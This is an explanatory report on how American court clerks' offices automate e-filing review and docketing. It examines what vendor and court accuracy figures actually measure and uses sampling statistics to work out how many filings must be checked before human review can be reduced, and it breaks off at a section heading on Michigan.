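# Reducing human review of automated court filing: how sampling rates should follow demonstrated accuracy

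## How courts automate filing work and why they check less over time

A court clerk's office keeps the official record of the cases in its court. Lawyers and litigants send it documents, in many places through an online portal. Staff check each document, accept it or send it back, classify it, enter it on the docket (the official list of events in a case) and keep confidential details out of public view. Deciding cases remains with judges. Over the past decade, a number of American clerks' offices have automated part of this work. Staff usually check everything the software does at first, then check less as the results start to look reliable. This is a sensible way to start, but justifying it takes more than showing that the software is accurate.

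### What a clerk does with a filing

*Electronic Court Filing Version 5.01* (2023), a common specification for e-filing systems published by the standards organisation OASIS, splits the court's side of the work into two stages. In the review stage, the court receives, validates and reviews a submission. In the record stage, it writes the documents and docket entries into its case management system, the database that holds its cases. In Texas, filers send their documents through a state portal, eFileTexas, in "envelopes" that can each hold several filings.

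Texas clerks have little discretion when they check a filing. The Judicial Committee on Information Technology's *Technology Standards* (2026), which bind every clerk who takes e-filings in the state, require clerks to accept a document unless a statute or court rule specifically authorises a refusal. A clerk may ask for corrections only for reasons on a closed list, such as a fee that is too low, a wrong case number or party name, an illegible scan, or a document addressed to a court that the office doesn't serve. The filer then has up to 72 hours to fix the problem and resubmit with the original file date. A clerk can therefore make a mistake by letting through a filing that needed correction or by returning one that met the rules.

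Filers choose a case type and a filing type from fixed lists, and the clerk checks the choice. There are more than two dozen filing types just for later filings in a civil case. The type affects the fee, since some types carry none. Filers who underpay get a standard notice asking them to resubmit under the correct type.

Entering the document on the docket can take some judgement too. When a motion arrives with a proposed order attached, an order of the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires the clerk to docket the whole filing as a motion and mention the unsigned order in the docket text. Docketing it as an order would put a false event into the case history.

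The Texas standards also let a clerk return a document that shows a Social Security number, a bank account number or a child's name and birth date. Documents marked as sensitive stay off the state's public search site. Here too, errors can go both ways, exposing confidential data or hiding public documents. The Texas Judicial Council's *Report and Recommendations* (2024) says filings are regularly labeled "sensitive" just to keep them from the public.

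### One filing, five robots

In April 2024 the vendor Tyler Technologies showed the Texas Judicial Council, the policy body for the state's courts, how its software processes court filings in Tarrant County. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024) describes five "robots", which are computer programs. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises state courts, defines robotic process automation in *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) as software that performs tasks by following business rules and predefined sequences of actions. Traditional versions don't use AI, but Tyler's product uses AI to read the documents and robots to act on what the AI finds.

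The robots typically work through the same screens a person would use, according to NCSC's *Process automation guidance for courts*, so a court can add them without rebuilding its systems. Court Technology Bulletin's *Clerk Bot* (2017) reported an early test in Okaloosa County, Florida, of a product from Computing Systems Innovations, which Tyler later bought. The software took about two minutes to enter information that took a person seven.

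Suppose a defendant's lawyer files an answer in a debt case in Tarrant County. (The filing is invented; the steps are Tyler's.)

1. Robot 1 monitors the eFileTexas review queue, finds the new envelope and locks it for automated review.
2. Robot 2 collects the envelope's details, downloads the PDF and classifies the document. It should come out as an answer, with the case number and the parties' names extracted from the text.
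3. Robot 3 compares what the lawyer typed into the portal with what the document contains. If the lawyer selected "motion" and the document is an answer, the mismatch helps determine what happens next.
4. Robot 4 makes any updates in eFileTexas and then accepts, returns or rejects the envelope. The updates can include a clearer description of the filing, or a move of the court's stamp to a blank part of the page.
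5. Robot 5 makes the docket entry in the county's own case management system, which has its own local codes.

The third step accounts for most of the errors caught, but it detects only disagreements between the form and the document. If the lawyer put the same wrong case number in both, the answer goes on the wrong docket unless another validation rule stops it. A misreading in the second step can also carry through to the fifth.

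In the year to April 2024, people still processed most filings in Tarrant County's county courts at law. The robots handled 18,358 of the 93,593 filings, just under a fifth, but more than any single member of staff.

### Kinds of review, and what review is for

Under full review, a person checks every item the software has processed. Texas seems to have begun close to this. According to NCSC, once the software was running, staff processed filings by reviewing the software's decisions.

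Under sampled review, a person checks only some of the processed items, chosen by a stated rule, such as drawing one filing in twenty at random.

When staff review only flagged exceptions, they also check only part of the work, but the software selects which part. Charlotte County, Florida, handles filings this way. According to Smart Cities Connect, its system extracts the data from filings that look fine and routes any filing "in question" to staff.

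Software completes a hands-off filing without a person checking it first. Vendors also call this "lights out" processing, and according to Tyler's slides, over 40% of Palm Beach County's filings are handled this way. A person may still check a sample of these filings afterwards.

Flagged exceptions are not a representative sample of filings, because the software flags only what it cannot resolve. When it misreads a document without detecting a problem, it raises no flag, and staff who review only flagged filings will never see the error. They could handle every exception correctly for a year and learn almost nothing about the filings that bypassed the queue.

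Human review corrects individual filings, measures the software's error rate (the share of processed items that contain at least one error of a defined kind), and supplies corrected examples for retraining. An office that mainly wants to correct filings should assign staff to those likely to contain errors. An office that wants to measure the error rate needs a random sample that includes routine filings, because checking only suspicious filings would overstate the rate and checking only easy ones would understate it. For retraining, the useful filings are the ones the software gets wrong or has rarely processed.

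A single review by one clerk can serve all of these purposes, but only if the office plans for it. In Charlotte County, the changes staff make go back into the system's knowledge base, which covers correction and retraining. To measure anything, the office would also have to record how many filings staff reviewed, how it chose them, and what the software produced before anyone changed it. The OASIS specification for e-filing already allows a court to send on the clerk's corrected data together with the filer's unmodified original. If an office kept the software's original output in the same way, it would have data for calculating an error rate.

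Accounts of successful projects tend to conflate training with measurement. In Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale*, Ashley Arnold, the county's court technology manager, says, "We trust the system because we trained it." Training is a reason to expect better results, but the office has to check the retrained version to find out how much better they are.

### Why offices want to check less

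The main reason is volume. Tyler's slides for the Judicial Council give a Texas total of over 9.4 million envelopes a year and an average of 2.15 minutes for a clerk to review and process each one inside eFileTexas. That comes to about 337,000 hours a year, which Tyler equates to over 161 full-time staff. The arithmetic holds for a working year of 2,080 hours, but these are a vendor's figures from a sales presentation. They also leave out the work of docketing in each county's own system.

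Dallas County lawyers can also file around the clock, and Sal (2026), in *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight*, describes overnight backlogs that staff struggled to clear each morning. Filings there used to wait 48 hours. Tyler Technologies gives the county's load as nearly 200,000 envelopes a month. That seems inconsistent with the 983,000 filings a year in its own 2024 slides, so one of the two numbers presumably covers a different set of courts. In Tyler's *Tarrant County Clerk*, the clerk recalls a backlog of thousands when the county's courts reopened after the pandemic. Demand isn't easing, either. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports 62% more federal filings from non-prisoners without lawyers in fiscal 2025 than in 2019.

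The Texas standards require clerks to act on a filing the same business day, or by the end of the next one when that is impracticable. An office that runs two days behind because it checks every filing is breaking this rule on ordinary filings.

Automation alone doesn't remove this pressure, and it can shift it elsewhere. In the Texas case study in NCSC's guide, the software ran through the weekend, and staff came in on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for them. They told the court they felt permanently behind, so the court limited the software to business hours. That relieved the staff but gave up some of the speed the court had paid for. As long as people check every filing, the office can't process filings faster than they can check them.

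The figure of 161 posts combines two savings. Staff save time when they check the work instead of doing it, and they save more when they stop checking. The 2.15 minutes is the time a clerk takes to do the job by hand, and checking a finished result probably takes less. The figure therefore overstates what an office that has already automated would gain from cutting review.

The Texas court in NCSC's study made the second saving gradually. It started with one case type, where the software got only about 60% of its decisions right at first. Staff reviewed the decisions and fed back corrections. As the results improved, the court added case types with higher volumes. NCSC's shorter account, *Improving document processing with automation*, says that staff "spent less and less time reviewing the output" as the technology improved. Dallas County also began with lower-risk filings, whose results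 clerks could validate before the county automated more. Starting small is good practice and limits the damage if the software is poor. Both accounts describe growing confidence, but neither gives a sample size or the error rate at which the office decided it could check less.

### The argument for checking less

A court office's confidence in its automated filing may well be justified. The office has an accuracy figure from past review and concludes that it can safely review fewer filings from now on. It needs five premises to draw that conclusion from the figure.

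1. The accuracy figure counts the errors that matter. NCSC puts the Texas software at almost 95% accuracy, for instance, but a figure like that could treat a clumsy docket description and an exposed Social Security number as one error each, or leave one of them out altogether.

2. Staff checked enough filings. Fifty filings without a mistake are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about an error that turns up once in several hundred.

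3. Reviewers notice the errors before them. The figure comes from what reviewers caught, so it depends on their detection rate, the share of the errors put before them that they notice. As an illustration, if reviewers corrected 10 filings in 1,000 but noticed only half of the faulty ones, the true error rate was 2%, not 1%.

4. New filings resemble those already checked. Dallas County added 20 docket codes in its second phase, and results from the first phase can't vouch for them. The way an office uses the software can change as well. Tyler Technologies' *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023) reported that the Tarrant County robots had returned 7 of the 12,240 filings they handled in the county courts at law between January and early November 2023. The slides of April 2024 gave 220 returns out of 18,358 for the preceding year. If Tyler counted the same way both times, at least 213 of those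 returns came after early November. Returns are not errors, and the jump may reflect a deliberate change in the rules. Still, accuracy figures from the summer would have described software that hardly ever sent anything back.

5. The errors let through cost less than the review saved. Tyler's savings estimates for other counties assume a clerk's pay of $50,000 a year. At that rate 2.15 minutes of work costs about 86 cents, so skipping 100 checks of that length saves about $86. (This is an illustration, and it ignores overheads.) A single missed error that costs the court and the parties more than that in those 100 filings wipes out the gain.

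The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false, however good the evidence for the other four. A huge sample doesn't help if the reviewers were skimming, or if they were careful but the office has since started automating a new case type. The fifth premise also depends on the first four, because they provide the estimate of how many errors will get through.

When the argument fails, the accuracy figure is no longer a reason to cut review, but the office still needs a separate reason to go back to checking everything. Some of the argument's premises also bear on full review. If reviewers miss most of the errors in front of them, for example, the office can't trust its accuracy figure, but full review doesn't give it much protection either.

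## What an accuracy figure for court filings measures

An accuracy figure is the number of items the software got right divided by the number somebody checked. Before an office uses one to justify cutting review, it has to know what counted as an item and what counted as right. Most published figures for automated court filing come without these definitions, and several percentages that look like accuracy figures measure something else.

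### Texas and Palm Beach County

NCSC says the accuracy of the Texas software, which checks whether e-filings meet the state's minimum standards, rose from about 60% to "almost 95%, which is better than human performance". If both numbers count the same thing, errors fell from about 40 in every 100 to about 5.

The 95% figure is hard to interpret because NCSC doesn't say whether it counts whole filings or separate pieces of data. NCSC also gives no sample size and doesn't say how accurate the staff were. The figure appears only in the shorter of its two accounts. The longer one, in the NCSC guide of September 2025, is based on an interview with Casey Kennedy, director of information services for the Texas courts, and says only that the software is more accurate than people. When the guide explains how the court knew the software was performing well, it discusses time. The clerk already had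 good data on how long staff took to approve a filing, so the court could calculate what it saved. The court may have measured accuracy just as carefully, but neither account describes how.

Palm Beach County's early test is somewhat better documented. In *Humanizing Justice*, Brunette reports that staff tried the software on a limited number of document types in 2018. They trained it on hundreds of documents, then audited every document it tagged and indexed. The software was 98% to 99% accurate on the audited documents, and this figure has no sampling error because staff checked them all. But Brunette, a consultant writing for Thomson Reuters, doesn't say how many documents staff audited or what counted as an error, and the county had designed the pilot to be low-risk.

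The county has since moved well beyond the pilot. The 2024 slides from Tyler Technologies put hands-off processing at over 40% of filings. Sal (2025), in *On the Docket*, says the county now automates more than 50,000 documents a month and that people review about half of them. Sal runs AI automation at Tyler, so this too is the vendor's account, and the two shares may have different denominators. If the other half go through unreviewed, that is some 25,000 documents a month. At the pilot's accuracy, 250 to 500 of those would contain an error. (This is an illustration. The county now automates many more kinds of filing, and no published figure shows whether the pilot's accuracy held up.)

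Sal also mentions an unnamed county that began with simple, low-volume filings, such as change-of-address notices and lawyers' notices of appearance, and got 85% accuracy. Taken at face value, this means roughly one in seven of the easiest filings went wrong. The county still moved on to higher-volume work "after seeing the program's accuracy".

### Counting the filings that software hands to a person

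An accuracy figure of 85% may make software look more error-prone than it is, because the figure depends on how the office counts handovers, the filings that the software passes to a clerk. Suppose the software receives 100 filings, completes 90, hands 10 to a clerk, and gets 5 of the 90 wrong. Its accuracy is 85% if handovers count as failures, 94% if the office leaves them out, and 95% if they count as correct. An office that wants to stop checking completed filings needs the 94% figure, because 5 of every 90 completed filings would then go through with errors.

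The headline figures from Dallas and Fulton counties also measure the share of filings that the software finishes without handing them over to a person. They don't measure how many of those filings it finishes correctly. An office could raise its share by setting the software to hand over fewer doubtful filings, but errors would probably rise too.

In Dallas County, according to Tyler Technologies, AI "fully" processes 90% of district family and civil filings and 70% of county probate and civil filings. Tyler also says the county expects to double its automation volume by adding the remaining docket codes. That would be impossible if 90% of all filings were already automated, so the percentages probably cover only filings under the codes already automated, unless the remaining codes bring in whole new kinds of case. The county plans to start on those codes once it deems its first two phases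 "lights out", so people may still be checking some of the filings that AI "fully" processes. The county's technology manager says staff see fewer errors every day, but Tyler doesn't give an error count.

Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* reports 93% "lights-out" (fully automated) processing in Fulton County, Georgia, across two courts and more than 83,000 documents. If the 93% applies to documents, about 77,000 of them went through without human review. The chief deputy clerk says the office put rules in place from the start and tested the software "one document at a time". Neither the county nor Tyler says how many of the 77,000 were processed incorrectly.

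### Why a return rate is not an error rate

Tarrant County's return rate is the figure easiest to mistake for an error rate. In the county courts at law, the software returned 220 of 18,358 filings, which Tyler Technologies presents in its slides as "only 1.19%". In the probate courts, it returned 228 of 12,755, or just under 1.8%.

Returning a filing is often correct, for example when a lawyer leaves out the case number. The software makes an error when it returns a filing it should have accepted or accepts one it should have returned, and the return rate counts neither kind of error. All 220 returns could have been correct, and any number of the other 18,138 filings could have been wrongly accepted. Software that accepted every filing would have a return rate of zero, no matter how many it should have returned.

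If the Tarrant software were 95% accurate per filing, about 918 of the 18,358 filings would be faulty. (Nobody has published an accuracy figure for Tarrant, so this example uses the Texas one.) Even if all 220 returned filings were faulty, nearly 700 other faulty filings would not have been returned, and the return rate would still be 1.2%.

Return rates depend heavily on what filers send in. The District Clerk, a separate office in the same county, returned 8,184 of the 106,149 e-filings in its fiscal 2026 figures, or 7.7% (Tarrant County District Clerk's *Newsletter*, 2026). The newsletter prints 8.35% because it divides returns by acceptances instead of by all filings received. The office returned 3.1% of the criminal filings it received and 10.9% of the family filings. It also returned 13.2% of filings that open a case, compared with 7.1% of later ones.

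The reasons for returns support the same conclusion. InfoTrack's *How to Avoid Common Florida eFiling Pitfalls*, a vendor's guide, lists the filers' mistakes that sent documents to Florida's correction queue. About 23% of the documents had a missing or wrong case style (the heading that names the parties), 20% lacked a correct case number, and 16% were illegible, corrupt or blank. These percentages could have come from as few as 74 documents, so the exact proportions shouldn't be given much weight.

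The gap between Tarrant's return rates, 1.2% for the software and 7.7% for the District Clerk's office, may partly reflect differences in the filings each handled. The County Clerk, whose office runs the software, started with high-volume documents that carry no fee, according to Tyler Technologies, so those filings could not be returned for underpayment. The software may also have passed doubtful filings to staff, in which case any returns would count in the staff's figures.

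### Fields, filings and envelopes

For each filing, the software has to get several things right: the case number, the document type, the parties' names, the filing date, and perhaps whether the public may see it. Suppose there are five such fields, the software gets each one right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another no more likely. The share of documents with no error in any field is then

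0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95.

With ten fields it is about 0.90. One vendor could advertise 99% and another 95% for identical work, and neither would be lying.

Mistakes may well cluster, since a bad scan can spoil every field on the page, and clustering raises the share of documents with no mistakes. With five fields per document and 99% accuracy on each field, about 95% of documents would have no mistakes if the mistakes were independent, and 99% would have none if the mistakes all fell on the same documents. The actual share lies somewhere in that range, and the office has to check whole documents to find it.

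The unit being counted greatly affects what the Texas figure means. If "almost 95%" means 95% of filings, a load the size of Tarrant's would contain the 918 faulty filings mentioned above. If it means 95% of fields, and each filing has five fields with independent mistakes, only about 77% of filings would be free of error and about 4,150 would be faulty. Counting by envelope also changes the result, because an envelope of three filings, each 95% likely to be right, has about an 86% chance of being entirely right.

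An audit of court records kept by people shows how much accuracy figures can differ between total counts and individual files. The Judicial Council of California (2020) compared the filing counts that San Diego's superior court had reported for fiscal 2017–18 with the court's own records. The totals differed by 51 out of 484,527, or about 0.01%, and the mental health counts matched at 1,509. The auditors then checked ten case files from each of five case types. Six of the 50 files had errors, and all six were mental health files.

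The errors were in the filing dates. Staff had mostly entered the day the mental health office received the petition, which was usually a few days after filing and in one case 35 days after. Five of the six cases were still counted in the right month. So the error rate for mental health cases was zero by total count, 60% by case file, and 10% if an error means a case reported in the wrong month. Ten files are far too few to estimate a rate for all 1,509 cases, but they do show that a total can be correct even when many of the entries behind it are wrong.

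### Which errors come to light without an audit

Even an office that counts whole filings has to decide which mistakes to include. At least five kinds matter for the clerk's work, and some are much more likely to be noticed than others.

Wrongly returned filings are the most visible errors, because the filer gets a notice, knows the filing was in order, and has a reason to call the clerk's office. But many filers will probably make the change the notice asks for and resubmit, because that is quicker than arguing. To the office, the error then appears to be a filer's mistake that has been corrected.

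When the software wrongly accepts a filing, the filer has what they wanted and won't complain. The other side might object if the defect affects the case, but nobody outside the office is likely to report that a filing fee was a few dollars short.

A document filed in the wrong case is missing from one docket and doesn't belong in the other. Someone waiting for it will notice, such as a lawyer looking for an answer that was due last week or a judge who asks for it at a hearing. But a proof of service in a case with little activity could stay misplaced for months.

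Entering the wrong document type is a subtler error, because the document is in the right place and anyone who opens it can see what it is, but people who rely on the label can be misled. If the software enters a motion as a notice, the motion may not appear on a list of motions awaiting a ruling, and the lawyer may not discover the error until they wonder why no ruling has come.

Exposed confidential data is probably the hardest error to discover without an audit. The filer assumes the court has hidden a Social Security number, and the person it belongs to may not know the filing exists. A stranger who finds the number has little reason to tell the clerk, and some benefit from staying silent. Hiding a public document by mistake is also hard to detect, because people rarely ask for a document they have never heard of.

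Hardly anyone reports a filing that was wrongly accepted, so an office that judges its software by complaints will hear mostly about wrongly returned filings. It may respond by making the software accept more filings. Complaints will then fall, but some of the errors will have become wrong acceptances.

Some courts check filings systematically for problems. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Quality Assurance Process*, case managers review every filing within 24 hours of receipt and tell the filer about any deficiency. Common deficiencies listed by the court include a missing attorney, a wrong caption or case number, and attachments filed incorrectly. A daily check like this should catch many filings made in the wrong case. But the listed deficiencies are filers' mistakes, so counting them wouldn't measure how accurate an office's software is.

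A single percentage treats all these mistakes alike, so an office deciding whether to cut review needs a separate error rate for each kind.

### Is the software better than the staff?

NCSC says the Texas software beats human performance, and Brunette says the Palm Beach machines "far outperformed" people. Neither source gives an accuracy figure for the people. The claims may still be true, since audits have found many mistakes in clerks' work.

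The Dallas County Auditor's *FY2021 Justice of the Peace Precinct 4, Place 1 Audit* (2023) examined one local court whose clerks entered cases by hand. The clerks had entered the wrong filing date in 7 of the 40 dismissed cases reviewed and in 4 of 20 disposed cases. They had also set up 6 of 20 civil cases with an incorrect case number or type, and posted one plaintiff's payment to the wrong case. These rates are high, but they aren't a general human error rate. The samples are small, and the court couldn't produce some of the files. The civil cases also came from an exception list of cases where nobody had paid the filing fee when the case was filed, so problems were more likely among them.

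The same audit found 2,333 civil cases in the e-filing queue that staff had neither accepted nor rejected, some of which had waited as long as five months. An accuracy figure leaves these out because it covers only filings that staff have processed. The strongest argument for software is probably its speed, and comparing accuracy alone will understate how much a court with such a backlog could gain.

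Other clerks have done much better in audits. For the Judicial Council of California's *Audit of the Superior Court of California, County of Colusa* (2026), auditors checked 60 case files, ten from each of six case types, to see whether the court had classified each filing correctly for the state's statistics. They concluded that the court had reported accurate data. Colusa is a tiny court, with about 14 staff and some 7,000 new cases a year, and its auditors were asking a narrower question than the ones in Dallas. Measured human accuracy therefore depends on the court, the kind of error and how the auditors picked their files, so a claim of "better than human" accuracy doesn't mean much unless it specifies which humans and how accurate they were.

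A fair comparison of software and staff would use the same filings for both. Courts tend to give software the routine filings and leave the rest to people, which makes the software look better by comparison. Suppose staff handle 300 routine filings and 700 difficult ones, and get 99% of the routine ones and 90% of the difficult ones right. Their overall accuracy is about 93%. Software that handles only routine filings and gets 97% of them right would look more accurate than the staff, even though its error rate on routine filings is three times theirs.

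Both sides of the comparison also need the same definition of an error. The Dallas auditors counted wrong filing dates as errors. If the software's score covers only the document type, a wrong date doesn't lower it.

The hardest part of measuring accuracy is establishing the correct answers. Usually a clerk corrects the software's output, and the office counts the corrections as errors. This treats the clerk as always right, so the software can at best equal the clerk. Scoring the software against the court's past docket entries has the same flaw. If 5% of those entries are wrong, flawless software would match them only 95% of the time. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may also accept its mistakes, which would inflate the score.

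The vendor's own claims have this problem. On its product page *Automated Court Document Processing Solutions*, Tyler Technologies promises that the software will docket filings "exactly as they would have been by your human team" and with "zero mistakes". Both can be true only if the human team never makes a mistake. The company provides no test or error count with the promise. In its Dallas account, it argues more modestly that clerks used to interpret filings differently, while automation applies the same logic every time. That consistency is a real advantage, but if a rule is wrong, the software will repeat the error whenever it applies that rule.

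An office could compare the software's accuracy with a clerk's by having each process the same random sample of filings separately. Two experienced colleagues who had seen neither result would work out the correct entries from the documents, and a third would settle any disagreements. The office would score the software and the clerk against those entries. This costs far more per filing than ordinary review, but an office wouldn't need to do it often.

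Showing that the software is more accurate than clerks doesn't show that an office can stop reviewing its filings. An office that already has the software is choosing between using it alone and having a clerk check its work. If the software gets 95% of filings right and a reviewer corrects 60% of the faulty ones (both numbers are illustrations), 98% of filings end up right. Dropping review would then raise the error rate from 2% to 5%.

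### What courts have published about their methods

No court appears to have published both how it measured its filing software's accuracy, including the sample size, and the error rate at which it would cut review. Palm Beach comes closest. It audited every document in its pilot, but the number of documents and the threshold are missing. The accounts of Texas, Tarrant, Dallas and Fulton include neither a sample size nor a threshold, though some of these offices may well have unpublished written criteria.

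California has published this kind of rule, though for statistics that people compile. The state's reporting manual, as quoted by the Judicial Council of California, defines the error rate as the difference between the reported and correct values, divided by the reported value. If the rate reaches 2% for any one data element in a case type, the court must submit a corrected report within 60 days. San Diego's reported juvenile delinquency count of 1,670 was 49 too high, an error rate of 2.9%, so the court had to amend it even though its overall total was almost perfect.

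The 2% is a tolerance for statistics, and a clerk's office shouldn't use it to decide when to stop checking filings. It applies to net totals, where a case counted twice cancels out one that was omitted, and it doesn't cover exposed data. The office could adopt the same form of rule, with a written definition of the error, a limit for each case type as well as for the whole, and a stated consequence for exceeding a limit.

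The San Diego auditors had also planned to check ten felony cases, but they couldn't draw a sample because the court's old case management system couldn't produce a list of the 12,200 felony filings behind the reported count. A clerk's office would face the same problem if it couldn't list the filings its software had completed.

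## How many filings must be checked to find errors

Once an office has defined what counts as an error and can list the filings its software completed, it must decide how many to check. If the software gets one filing in 300 wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 85% of the time, so the office probably couldn't tell the software from one that makes no errors. A short calculation gives the chance that a sample contains an error and shows how much an error-free sample proves.

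### The chance that a sample contains an error

Take an office whose software handles 1,530 filings a month, about what the robots handled in Tarrant County's county courts at law. Assume that 1% of these filings, or about 15 a month, contain an error. The office checks 5% of them at random, which is about 76. (Apart from the volume, all the figures for this office are illustrations.)

The chance that any one of the 76 is correct is 99%. The chance that two are both correct is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and each further filing multiplies the result by 0.99 again. The chance that all 76 are correct is therefore 0.99^76, or about 47%, which leaves a 53% chance that the sample contains at least one error. With p for the error rate and n for the number of filings checked, the general formula is

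chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In almost half of all months, this office would find no errors in its sample, even though about 15 faulty filings went onto the docket. It would find one error in about 36% of months and two or more in the rest. No single month's sample could show the true error rate, because one error in 76 is 1.3% and no errors is 0%. A manager who read the monthly results as a trend would think the software was improving or getting worse when it hadn't changed.

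Over a year the office checks 912 filings and should find about nine errors, and the chance of finding none drops to about one in 10,000. Combining the months works only if the software and the filings stay much the same all year.

### Random choice and independent errors

The formula requires a random choice, in which every filing has the same chance of selection. Border inspectors who check fruit and plants also have to judge a shipment from a sample, because they can't open every box. Under the International Plant Protection Convention's standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a choice is random only if the inspector follows a process fixed in advance, such as a table of random numbers. Inspectors who pick units without such a process may have a bias they aren't aware of. For instance, a clerk who picks filings off a screen might favour short documents, which are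 probably also easier for the software.

Taking every twentieth filing from a random starting point is simpler and usually works just as well, but it can miss or overcount errors that recur at the same interval.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that one faulty filing doesn't make another more likely. Software errors often aren't independent, because software repeats a mistake whenever the same conditions come up. How much that matters depends on how the office draws its sample. Suppose a bad update spoils 15 filings on one day and the rest of the month is fine. A random sample of 76 from the whole month still has a slightly better than even chance of including at least one of the 15, because a random draw is equally likely to pick any filing, whatever its date. If the office instead picks one working day at random and checks everything that arrived that day, it still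 checks about 5% of the month's filings, but its chance of finding the problem is only about 1 in 21.

Envelopes raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Tyler Technologies reports that the robots' 18,358 filings arrived in 13,147 envelopes, and filings that share an envelope also share a filer and often a case number. An office therefore learns more from 76 filings in 76 envelopes than from 76 filings in 50 envelopes. Inspectors can correct for samples drawn in groups, but IPPC points out that this requires knowing how strongly the faults cluster, which they generally don't know.

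Finally, the calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample, which is optimistic.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the office checks n filings and finds no errors. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero, but it does make high error rates implausible. Statisticians usually ask which error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. That rate is the upper bound at 95% confidence, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

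upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 76 clean filings this is 3.9%. A clean month is therefore compatible with software almost four times worse than the 1% assumed here.

If n filings are checked and none has an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This is because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, where e is about 2.718, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so pn has to be about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. For court filings, the upper bound is about 6% after 50 filings without an error and 1% after 300.

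The office can also choose the error rate it wants to rule out and calculate how many filings it has to check.

| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Filings to check if none is faulty | If one is faulty | If two are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The numbers for clean samples match IPPC's published table. The others are calculated the same way but include the chance of finding one or two errors. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 473 has a 0.9% chance of containing no errors and a 4.1% chance of containing exactly one, for a total of 5%. Finding no more than one error in 473 is therefore as convincing as finding none in 299.

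Ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks. Checking 76 filings a month, the example office would need four months to reach 299 checks and more than three years to reach 2,995. The best time to collect this evidence is before the office cuts review, because an office that still checks every filing reaches 2,995 in two months, with no extra work beyond recording the results.

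Using 95% confidence also means that some bad software will pass. If twenty offices each checked 299 filings from software with an error rate of exactly 1%, about one office would find no errors.

Good software will often fail, too. Software that gets 0.5% of filings wrong is well within a 1% limit, but a sample of 299 of its filings would contain no errors only 22% of the time. Allowing one error in 473 filings raises its chance of passing to 32%, and allowing two in 628 raises it to 39%. Software with an error rate of 0.1% would pass these three tests 74%, 92% and 97% of the time. An office that can check a larger sample should probably do so and allow an error or two. It should fix the sample size beforehand, though, because extending the sample until the result is acceptable gives bad software extra chances to pass.

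For the same reason, the Texas figure of almost 95% accuracy is hard to interpret because the sample size is missing. Five errors in 100 filings would be compatible with an error rate as high as about 10%, while 50 errors in 1,000 would put the upper bound near 6%.

An upper bound is a cautious limit, and offices shouldn't use it as their best guess of the error rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds compounds the caution. Suppose an office checks 299 filings for five kinds of error and finds none. The upper bound for each kind is 1%, and adding the five gives 5%. But none of the 299 filings had an error of any kind, so the upper bound for all five kinds together is still 1%.

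### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The formula uses the number of filings checked, and 5% of a small office's filings is a small number, so a 5% review rate may not suit every office.

IPPC gives an example in which inspectors always check 2% of a shipment and one unit in ten is infested. In a shipment of 100, they check two units and have a 19% chance of finding an infested one. In a shipment of 3,000, they check 60 and the chance is 99.8%. Checking 25 units in the small shipment and 29 in the large one would have given about a 95% chance in both.

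How much a 5% sample reveals depends on the size of the court. In Tarrant County's probate courts, the robots handled about 1,060 filings a month. A 5% sample there is 53 filings, which has a 41% chance of containing an error if 1% of filings are faulty. At the same error rate, a court with 200 automated filings a month would check ten and have about a 10% chance of finding an error, so it would learn almost nothing. If software handled all of Dallas County's 983,000 filings a year, a 5% sample would be about 4,100 filings a month. A month with no errors in that sample would put the error rate below 0.1%, so Dallas might be checking more than it needed to.

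Batch size matters a little when the sample is a sizeable part of the batch. Each correct filing that a reviewer checks and sets aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be faulty, so finding an error takes fewer checks. IPPC applies a correction for this once the sample exceeds 5% of the batch. To have a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of units are faulty, an inspector has to check 298 units in a batch of 100,000, 277 in a batch of 2,000 and 258 in a batch of 1,000. In a batch of 100, where 1% means a single faulty unit, the inspector has to check 95.

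For the 1,530 filings in the example, the corrected number is 276, which saves 23 checks. But the correction applies only to the question of whether at least 15 of that month's 1,530 filings were faulty. An office that wants to cut review needs to know about future filings. For that purpose, the whole month is only a sample of the software's work, so the office should use 299.

### Measuring errors and correcting them

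The example office's 76 checks catch an average of 0.76 errors a month, or roughly one every six weeks. The other 14 or 15 of the month's errors stay on the docket. The outgoing error rate, the share of filings still wrong after review and correction, falls only from 1% to 0.95%. Checking more filings changes the two results very differently:

| Share of the month's filings checked | Filings checked | Chance that the sample contains an error | Average number of errors left |
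|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 53% | 14.5 |
| 10% | 153 | 79% | 13.8 |
| 20% | 306 | 95% | 12.2 |
| 50% | 765 | over 99.9% | 7.7 |
| 100% | 1,530 | over 99.9% | 0 |

(These are calculations for a 1% error rate, without the correction for batch size.)

A 20% sample is large enough to show whether the error rate is below 1%, but it leaves four-fifths of the errors uncorrected. To correct half of them, the office has to check half of the filings. An office that moves from full review to a 5% sample makes 95% fewer corrections.

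At 2.15 minutes per filing (Tyler's figure for an envelope, so probably high for a single filing), checking all 1,530 filings takes about 55 hours a month, and checking 76 takes under three. The office has to decide whether saving about 52 hours of staff time a month is worth leaving 14 or 15 more errors on the docket.

Finding one error in a sample can help the office correct others with the same cause. If a reviewer notices that the software uses the wrong code for one kind of notice, the office can search the docket for every notice of that kind.

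### Gross failure in Michigan

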